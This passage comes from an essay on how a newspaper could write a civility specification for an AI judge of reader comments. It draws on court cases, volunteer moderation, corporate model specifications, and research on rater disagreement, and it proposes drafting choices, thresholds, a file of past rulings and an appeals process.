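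When they wrote the article, both scholars sat on the working board of an institute that promotes civil discourse. They present their proposals as modest and describe much of the evidence about incivility's effects as inconclusive.

### Volunteer moderators

Online moderators work under standards at least as loose as Southborough's, and they decide far more cases than any court. Wikipedia has a site-wide civility policy for its volunteer editors. The policy gives examples of incivility, such as name-calling and belittling other editors, but leaves much to judgment. Reddit has thousands of communities, each with rules written by the volunteers who run it. Many have a rule that amounts to little more than "be civil", so a joke that is normal in one community may get someone banned from another.

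It is hard to tell from the public record how consistently moderators apply these rules. Wikipedia publishes a log of blocked editors, but the log doesn't include remarks that administrators read and decided to ignore. On both sites, one person can usually act alone, so most decisions have no second opinion to compare them with. Volunteers also rarely get the joint training that coders do, so they may agree with one another less often than coders do.

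A site could measure this directly by taking a sample of comments that moderators had removed and a sample they had seen and left up, then having other moderators judge both without knowing the original decisions. It should also record who wrote each comment, because moderators may be more lenient with well-known contributors.

Both sites have procedures that make an inconsistent decision less harmful. Wikipedia's editors commonly give a series of increasingly serious warnings before an administrator blocks someone. The warnings partly solve the problem of fair notice, because an editor who didn't know that "did you even read the source?" would count as belittling will know after the first warning. If that warning was a mistake, the editor has lost very little.

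A blocked Wikipedia editor can ask for a review, which a different administrator normally handles. An elected committee handles disputes that the community can't resolve. Editors can consult its public decisions, but these aren't binding precedents as a higher court's rulings are. People banned from a Reddit community can write to its moderators, but the same small team usually reviews its own decision.

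Appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected because many people don't appeal. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 50 of 1,000 civil comments, and the second moderator who reviews each appeal also errs 5 percent of the time. If all 50 writers appeal, the site will restore 47 or 48 of the comments. If only 10 appeal, it will restore 9 or 10, and about 40 civil comments will stay hidden. Appeals also can't correct a bias that both moderators share.

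### What an automated enforcer lacks

These cases suggest five safeguards that help people enforce a vague standard fairly. Most AI judges would have none of these safeguards unless their designers added them.

| Safeguard | How it worked among people | What a site would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | A judge limited "harassment" to threats to health or safety | A written limit on what the rule covers |
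| Mild first sanction | A trial judge told Groia to stop, and he largely did | A record of each writer's earlier warnings |
| Reasons | Judges explained why Groia's legal mistakes did not make him guilty | A notice that identifies the words and the rule |
| Appeal | A higher court reversed the disciplinary panel | Review by someone with the power to overrule the AI judge |
| Precedent | Tribunals can follow the Supreme Court's reading of "reasonable basis" | A way to give the AI judge relevant past rulings |

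A narrow reading is the easiest to provide because the editor can write it into the specification. For instance, the newspaper might hide insults only when they target another commenter, and leave up rude remarks about officials. Mild first sanctions are also easy to implement. An AI judge that sees one comment at a time has no record of the writer's earlier warnings, but ordinary software can track them and choose the sanction.

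Giving useful reasons is harder. A language model can easily write a defense of its verdict, but the defense may not describe what produced the verdict. It is still useful if it identifies the words at issue and the rule applied to them, because the writer then has something more specific to dispute than "Your comment was uncivil."

An appeal is unlikely to help if the site sends the comment back to the same model with the same instructions, since the model will probably repeat its mistake. The writer needs a reviewer who can consider new information, such as the fact that the insult was a quotation, and who can decide that the rule itself was wrong for this case. An Ontario appeal judge in *Groia* warned that people who review a transcript later can miss the sense of the moment. An AI judge that reads a comment without the surrounding discussion has the same problem even when making the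 first decision.

Human enforcement also has serious weaknesses. Barron's lawsuit took almost three years to reach a ruling, and Groia's case took more than eight from the start of disciplinary proceedings, far longer than any newspaper could spend on a comment. An AI judge would have had no personal reason to take offence at Barron's remarks, so it might have applied Southborough's policy more evenly than Kolenda did. But it would still have been enforcing a policy that protected officials from their critics.

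## How should human disagreement shape the specification given to an AI judge?

When people disagree about whether a comment is uncivil, the specification writer can make a ruling, record the split, or have a person decide. The best choice depends on why people disagree and what will happen to the comment. AI developers face similar choices when they specify how their models should treat people.

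### How OpenAI and Anthropic write value words

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. Guidelines come last, and even a hint can override them. For example, in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentions swearing.

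OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) applies the same ranking to insults. If a user asks for a roast, the model should generally provide one, because the policy against abuse ranks below the request. Since the target has agreed to the mockery, OpenAI doesn't need to define the difference between cruel and friendly mockery. The newspaper can't use this solution for "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't," because the councillor hasn't agreed to be mocked.

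The Model Spec also contains worked examples, which usually pair a request with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. In an example for the 2025 rule on fairness, a user asks the model to grade a proof by a student called Mike and then an identical proof by a student called Maria, and the model must give both the same score. This settles one thing that fairness requires, but not whether a teacher may make allowances for a student who has been ill.

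In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, hoping that models would show good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The value closest to civility is care. It includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also cut most of its detailed rules about style, which should now depend more on users' preferences (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

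Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged. One new passage concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's January 2026 constitution as a move away from a simple list of rules. Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Some firm prohibitions remain, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including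 to rank responses.

On disrespect, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) instructs Claude to refuse to demean users in ways they would not want, even if the business deploying it asks it to. Claude has to work out what a particular user would want. Both companies therefore make the answer depend mainly on what the person addressed wants, but OpenAI does this by ranking instructions and Anthropic by describing how users should be treated.

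In a conversation, the difference may not matter much, because a model that is unsure can ask the user. An AI judge on a comment site can't ask the councillor, and it must treat writers of similar comments alike. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade values against each other. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide the boundaries itself and people would have nothing specific to dispute. This argument seems stronger for a judge that hides comments than for an assistant, since the writer of a hidden comment needs to know what to change. But OpenAI also accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters about a model's behavior.

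The company has a useful test for a rule, which is whether one reader can take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly complying with the rule or clearly breaking it. An editor could try this by writing ten comments that barely comply with the civility rule and ten that barely break it, then asking a colleague to sort them.

### Matching the draft to the disagreement

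The newspaper has at least eight ways to deal with disagreement in its specification, and each suits particular causes.

| Drafting choice | Disagreement it can help with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Split the concept into parts | Raters notice different features | The author drops a part because it is hard to judge |
| Name the community and setting | Raters imagine different audiences | The majority's manners become everyone's rule |
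| Rule on borderline cases by example | The wording leaves a known question open | The judge copies superficial features |
| Allow "reasonable people differ" | Raters hold different values or are undecided | The judge uses it to avoid hard cases |
| Ask for a predicted spread of opinion | Raters hold different values | The prediction is wrong |
| Choose whose views count | Groups hold different values | Whoever picks the panel picks the result |
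| Send disputed comments to people | The judge lacks context, or the case is new | Reviewers are slow and also disagree |
| Keep a file of rulings | The same question keeps coming back | A bad ruling lasts |

None of these choices does much about random error, which calls for repeated labels.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* splits its concept into parts, including dehumanizing speech, slurs, serious insults, and calls to exclude people because of a protected characteristic such as race, and has two tiers of severity. Two moderators who disagree about whether a post is hateful may find that one saw a slur and the other didn't recognize the word. They can resolve that much faster than an argument about what counts as hateful.

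A specification that keeps only the parts of a concept on which people agree can leave out important ones. With Coe, Kenski and Rains's five forms of incivility, it would keep vulgarity and drop disparaging remarks about ideas and behavior, so the site would police swearing and ignore much of the contempt. Low agreement is a good reason not to punish people for something, but the newspaper can still count it if readers care about it.

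Naming a community helps because it tells the judge whose norms to apply. The "relevant" norms in OpenAI's new document could be almost anybody's. "You're a disgrace" may be ordinary banter below a football report and cruel below an obituary. The newspaper could tell its judge to read each comment as a regular reader of its political stories would. Meta also allows for local differences. It sometimes treats a word as a stand-in for a protected group where people commonly use it that way, even though the word might look harmless to an outsider.

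But a site's regular readers are the people whom abuse hasn't driven away. If the most courteous readers have left, the judge will apply the standards of those who stayed. Naming a wider community still means choosing whose standards count. Oesterling and colleagues discuss a rule that an AI system should encourage "a sense of brotherhood", and point out that anyone who clarifies it must choose whose understanding of brotherhood takes precedence.

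Worked examples are most useful near the boundary. An obvious threat such as "You're scum and I know where you live" teaches little about what counts as uncivil. Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples in the Model Spec, several considerations point to the same answer, so the reader learns little about difficult cases. A better method is to change one thing at a time. If the newspaper leaves up "This budget is a joke" and hides "You're a joke", addressed to another commenter, the judge can learn that the target matters. The editor should then test it on "You wrote a joke of a budget", which still targets the budget, in case the judge has learned only to look for "you" near "joke". Giving a reason beside each example would help prevent that mistake and would also show readers the value choice behind the ruling.

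### Recording a split instead of settling it

Sometimes an editor has no good reason to prefer one side, or no need to. The judge can then answer "reasonable people differ". This answer needs its own rule, because a judge could use it for anything mildly difficult. The newspaper might allow it only if the judge can give a reason for each side and both reasons fit the facts in the thread. The newspaper should also compare how often the judge and the readers give this answer. If readers find 5 percent of comments debatable and the judge finds 30 percent, editors of a site with 1,000 comments a day would receive 300 cases instead of 50.

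A predicted spread of opinion gives more information. If the judge estimates what share of readers would call a comment uncivil, the newspaper can state in advance what share is enough to act on. The editors can derive this threshold from how bad they consider each kind of mistake:

threshold = cost of hiding a civil comment / (cost of hiding a civil comment + cost of leaving up an uncivil one)

Suppose the editors think hiding a comment that a reader finds civil is three times as bad as leaving up one that a reader finds uncivil. The threshold for hiding a comment is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent of readers. If 60 percent would call the councillor comment uncivil, it stays up. If the site only collapses comments behind a click, the editors might consider the two mistakes equally bad. The threshold would then fall to 50 percent, and the site would collapse the comment even though the split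 among readers is the same.

The editors can check the judge's accuracy by showing readers a sample of comments that it predicted about 75 percent of readers would object to. If only half object, the real threshold is far lower than the stated one.

This calculation weights every reader's opinion equally, which may be unfair when a comment is about a small group. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, would let the editors choose which kinds of people sit on the simulated panel. The software predicts the votes of many panels that fit the same description, so the verdict doesn't depend on one draw of raters.

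Suppose a comment sneers at people who live on a particular housing estate. A tenth of the newspaper's readers live there, and 80 percent of them would call the comment uncivil, compared with 30 percent of other readers. On a panel that mirrors the readership, 35 percent would call it uncivil, but that rises to 55 percent if residents hold half the seats. If the newspaper removes comments that at least 50 percent of the panel calls uncivil, whether this one is removed depends on how the panel is chosen.

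Editors influence the vote when they reserve seats for a comment's targets, but they also influence it when they make the panel mirror the readership, which gives nine tenths of the seats to people the comment doesn't concern. A stronger objection to reserved seats is that a general rule giving targets half of them would sometimes protect the wrong people. If a comment were about the council, councillors would help decide how harshly residents may criticize them. Something similar happened in Southborough, where the chair of a public meeting enforced courtesy toward his own board. The newspaper would need to specify which groups get reserved seats and why.

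### Sending comments to people

A newspaper that can't afford human review of every comment could use a program to find the disputed ones. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested how well programs can do this from the text alone. Using three collections of posts that people had rated for offensiveness, hate or toxicity, they trained a program to predict how widely each post's ratings would vary.

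They also wanted to distinguish posts that produce opposite opinions from posts that leave everybody unsure. For this they devised an opposition index:

index = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

One post was an April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump and fake news. Three raters called it offensive and three called it not offensive, so the index is 2 × 0.5 × 1, or 1. If all six had answered "maybe", the index would be 0. Another post condemned men who call their girlfriends insulting names, and quoted the insults. Three raters found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, for an index of 0.8. The newspaper could prevent some splits like the second by ruling that quoted insults don't count, but no wording of the rule will make people agree about the Trump joke.

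The correlation between predicted and actual variation ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the collection and the method. In the collection of toxic comments, the program predicted whether raters would disagree at all with an F1 of 0.92, the same score it would get by predicting disagreement every time. These comments came from the study in which people disagreed on about 85 percent of comments, so always predicting disagreement would be right about 85 percent of the time and miss no disputed comment.

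A correlation of 0.4 would still help a little. If predicted and actual disagreement both follow bell curves, sending editors the 20 percent of comments with the highest predictions would catch nearly 40 percent of the most disputed fifth, compared with 20 percent for a random selection. The true correlation may be higher, because most posts had only about four or five ratings, too few to measure disagreement well. The correlations were highest for the hate speech collection, which had about 11 ratings per post.

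Zhang and Çöltekin found that sharply opposed posts were the hardest to predict and that their programs often underestimated the opposition. An editor most needs to see those posts, so the newspaper should also review comments on which two AI judges disagree, comments whose writers appeal, and a small random sample of the rest. Of these checks, only the random sample could catch a mistake nobody has noticed or complained about.

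### Keeping a file of rulings

Once an editor has decided a difficult case, the newspaper shouldn't have to argue about it again. OpenAI compares the Model Spec with a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps. The newspaper could keep a file of its decided cases, recording each comment, the discussion around it, the verdict, the reason and the date. When a new comment arrives, software would find a few similar cases and give them to the AI judge with the specification.

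The difficult part is deciding which cases are similar. A program that looks for matching words might pair "The councillor can't read a budget" with "That boy can't read a timetable", written about a lost child, even though the first criticises an official's work and the second mocks a private person. A judge given the reason for the earlier ruling is more likely to notice the difference than one given only the verdict.

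A new ruling can also change the judge's verdicts on earlier cases. Berlin and Swanda rerun the same test conversations after every change to a definition, to check that it fixed the problem without creating others. The newspaper could likewise rerun its judge on the whole file after each new ruling. If a ruling about columnists changes the verdict on a comment about a school caretaker, an editor can correct the ruling's wording before anyone's post is removed.

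Some rulings will be wrong from the start. If an editor once hid "the mayor is a coward", the judge might follow that ruling and hide every accusation of cowardice for years. When an appeal succeeds, the editor should reconsider the ruling as well as the comment. If the ruling was mistaken, the editor should mark it as overruled rather than delete it, because older decisions cannot be explained without it.

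### A specification for the newspaper's comments

Suppose the newspaper begins with a one-line definition, "A comment is uncivil if it is unnecessarily disrespectful." The newspaper comments that Coe, Kenski and Rains studied included "Texting while driving is stupid", a reference to the "morons in the state capital", and one that called someone a "pompous ass". The definition doesn't settle whether any of these is uncivil. "Stupid" is disrespectful, but a strong word may be necessary to discourage a dangerous habit. "Morons" may be a needless insult or an honest expression of anger at a government. Even "pompous ass" might seem necessary to someone replying to an hour of condescension.

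A longer draft could read as follows:

1. Read the article and the comments to which this one replies. Judge the comment as a regular reader of the site's news stories would.
2. Record separately whether the writer insults a person or group, disparages an idea or conduct, accuses somebody of lying, or swears.
3. For an insult, record the target: another commenter, a private person, or a public official criticized in that role.
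4. Ignore insulting words that the writer quotes in order to report or criticize them.
5. If a regular reader could reasonably answer either way, record "could be either" and give a reason for each answer.
6. Hide the comment only if it clearly insults another commenter or a private person. Leave up insults to officials.
7. Send the comment to an editor if these instructions do not cover its target.

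Threats and attacks on people's rights would fall under a separate and stricter rule, since a person can make them politely.

Under this draft, "Texting while driving is stupid" disparages conduct and stays up. Coe, Kenski and Rains's definition of aspersion covers disparaging words about behavior, so the comment does have an uncivil feature. It is allowed anyway because, under the draft, readers may condemn what people do in harsh words, even if a reader who texts at the wheel feels insulted. An editor who put courtesy first could ask for "dangerous" instead of "stupid" without losing much of the argument, but would also have to police every other harsh word about conduct.

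"Morons in the state capital" most naturally refers to the politicians who work there. The draft labels this an insult to officials and leaves the comment up, because its author values the freedom to scorn people in power more than a polite discussion of them. The downside is that some readers may avoid threads where commenters call every politician a moron, and most complaints would keep their meaning if "politicians" replaced "morons". If the discussion shows that the commenter means everyone who lives in the capital, the targets are private people and the site hides the comment.

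The newspaper hides "pompous ass" if it is about another commenter, who came to the site to take part in a discussion, but leaves it up if it is about the governor. The draft doesn't cover one of the newspaper's columnists, who is neither an official nor quite a private person, so under the seventh instruction the comment goes to an editor. The editor might decide that columnists can expect rude replies because they publish opinions for a living. But the newspaper has an interest in protecting its staff, so it would be better for someone outside the newsroom to make the ruling, which then goes in the file.

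Another advantage of a narrow removal rule is that coders don't have to agree on every comment. They may never agree on whether "can't read a budget" is an insult or a criticism of the councillor's work, but the comment stays up in either case.

### One concept for three uses

A newspaper that only wants to measure incivility can drop the sixth instruction and keep the rest. Berlin and Swanda similarly give each conversation two labels, one for whether somebody tried to cause or obtain harm and one for whether harmful material appeared. The labels can differ, as when a user asks a chatbot to summarize an online discussion without knowing that it contains harassment. A single label would lose that distinction. With two, a company that wants to block harmful text can act on the second label, and one investigating repeat offenders can use the first.

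To measure incivility, the newspaper would report each part separately and give a range to account for comments that could go either way. It would also have to keep the specification fixed. Suppose the share of comments with insults to private people rises from 12 to 15 percent in the month when an editor rules that columnists count as private. Readers may have become ruder, or the newspaper may just be counting more comments as such insults. It could find out which by having the judge label a sample of comments from both months under both versions of the specification.

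Training needs more than one version of the specification. A classifier that sorts readers' comments should learn from every rater's label and from the recorded target, so it can predict how opinion would split. A model that writes replies to readers can follow a stricter rule than the readers do, because nobody loses the right to speak if the model avoids a borderline sneer. Its developers can therefore reward only replies that nearly all readers consider civil.

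This strictness should apply to how the model addresses people. Applying it to everything the model writes for them would do harm, because a resident who asks for help with an angry letter to the council needs a letter that sounds angry. The developers could use something like OpenAI's ranking and treat courtesy as a default that the resident's request can override.

Removing a comment requires the narrowest version, a notice naming the words at issue, and an appeal to someone who can overrule the judge. The newspaper should also have separate raters apply the sixth instruction to new comments before the judge enforces it, since a narrow rule can still be unclear. The table compares the results.

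| Comment | Measuring incivility | Training a model that replies to readers | Removing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texting while driving is stupid" | Count as disparaging conduct | Prefer "dangerous", especially to a reader who admits doing it | Leave up |
| "Morons in the state capital" | Count as an insult to officials | Avoid unless a user asks for satire | Leave up |
| "Pompous ass" | Count as an insult and record the target | Avoid unless a user asks for it | Hide if the target is a commenter or private person |
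| "The councillor either can't read a budget or hopes we can't" | Record that it could be either | State which figures seem wrong | Leave up |

### What splitting a concept can lose

A reader might accept every ruling in the draft and still feel that it misses what makes a comment section unpleasant. For example, "Well done, Dave. Somebody had to state the obvious" contains praise, no swearing and no accusation of lying. A judge that checks the parts one at a time could easily find nothing wrong, although Dave will notice the contempt. Or 40 people might each post one mildly mocking reply to Dave, harmless on its own, but together the replies may drive him off the site.

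Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about OpenAI's revision. The company removed instructions about kindness and loving humanity and described this as cutting style guidance, but he argues that they were never merely about style. Someone who divides a value into parts can lose something by misclassifying it, as well as by leaving it out.

The newspaper can measure some of this loss by asking readers for an overall judgment of a few hundred comments before they see any list of parts. Suppose most readers call 200 of the comments uncivil and the judge finds an insult, a disparaging remark, an accusation or swearing in 150 of them. An editor should read the other 50. If 30 contain mock praise like the remark to Dave, the draft needs a new part and a pair of examples. If the remaining 20 have nothing obvious in common, the newspaper can keep readers' overall rating as a separate measure.

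I don't think the newspaper should remove those 20 comments, though. Readers may be right that they are uncivil, but the newspaper couldn't tell the commenters what to change. The overall rating is more useful for showing that the list is incomplete than for justifying a sanction.

Mobbing needs a different solution because it arises from many comments together, so a judge would have to read the whole thread. If 40 people mob one commenter, the newspaper might slow down replies to that commenter instead of deciding which of the 40 broke a rule.

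The objection goes deeper if civility is essentially contested, because people then disagree about how much each part matters as well as which parts to include. Splitting the concept doesn't settle that disagreement. The draft above ranks frankness about officials over courtesy to them, and someone with the opposite ranking could use the same list of parts to write the opposite removal rule. But splitting does let that person identify the sentence they want to change.

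### Who should make these choices?

At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec. Dozens have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI reports that consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. That is encouraging, but people who chose to work for the same company may agree more easily than others would, just as the newspaper's editors might agree easily about whether to protect columnists.

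OpenAI has also asked outsiders, through a program called collective alignment. In 2025, it surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Most of their views matched, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. In its March 2026 article, OpenAI said public feedback had led to many changes since the first version, but gave no figures. This is evidence that public input can alter a specification, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI gave up something it wanted because the public opposed it. A high overall match could also come mostly from questions on which few people disagree.

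The newspaper should ask people about particular comments, because nearly everyone supports "respect", including people who would disagree about whether "morons in the state capital" is disrespectful. A panel could rule on 30 borderline comments after learning what would happen to each writer, and the editors could publish its reasons. The panel should include randomly chosen readers, readers whose comments the site has hidden, and readers who stopped commenting because of abuse. A survey of current commenters would miss the last two groups.

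The panel's job also depends on the cause of the disagreement. If people disagree about whether regular readers take a phrase as an insult, the panel supplies evidence, which a larger survey could correct. Whether officials deserve protection from insults is a choice, so more data can't correct the panel's answer. The editors could still reject that answer, for instance because a majority wants to silence an unpopular group, but they should publish their reasons.
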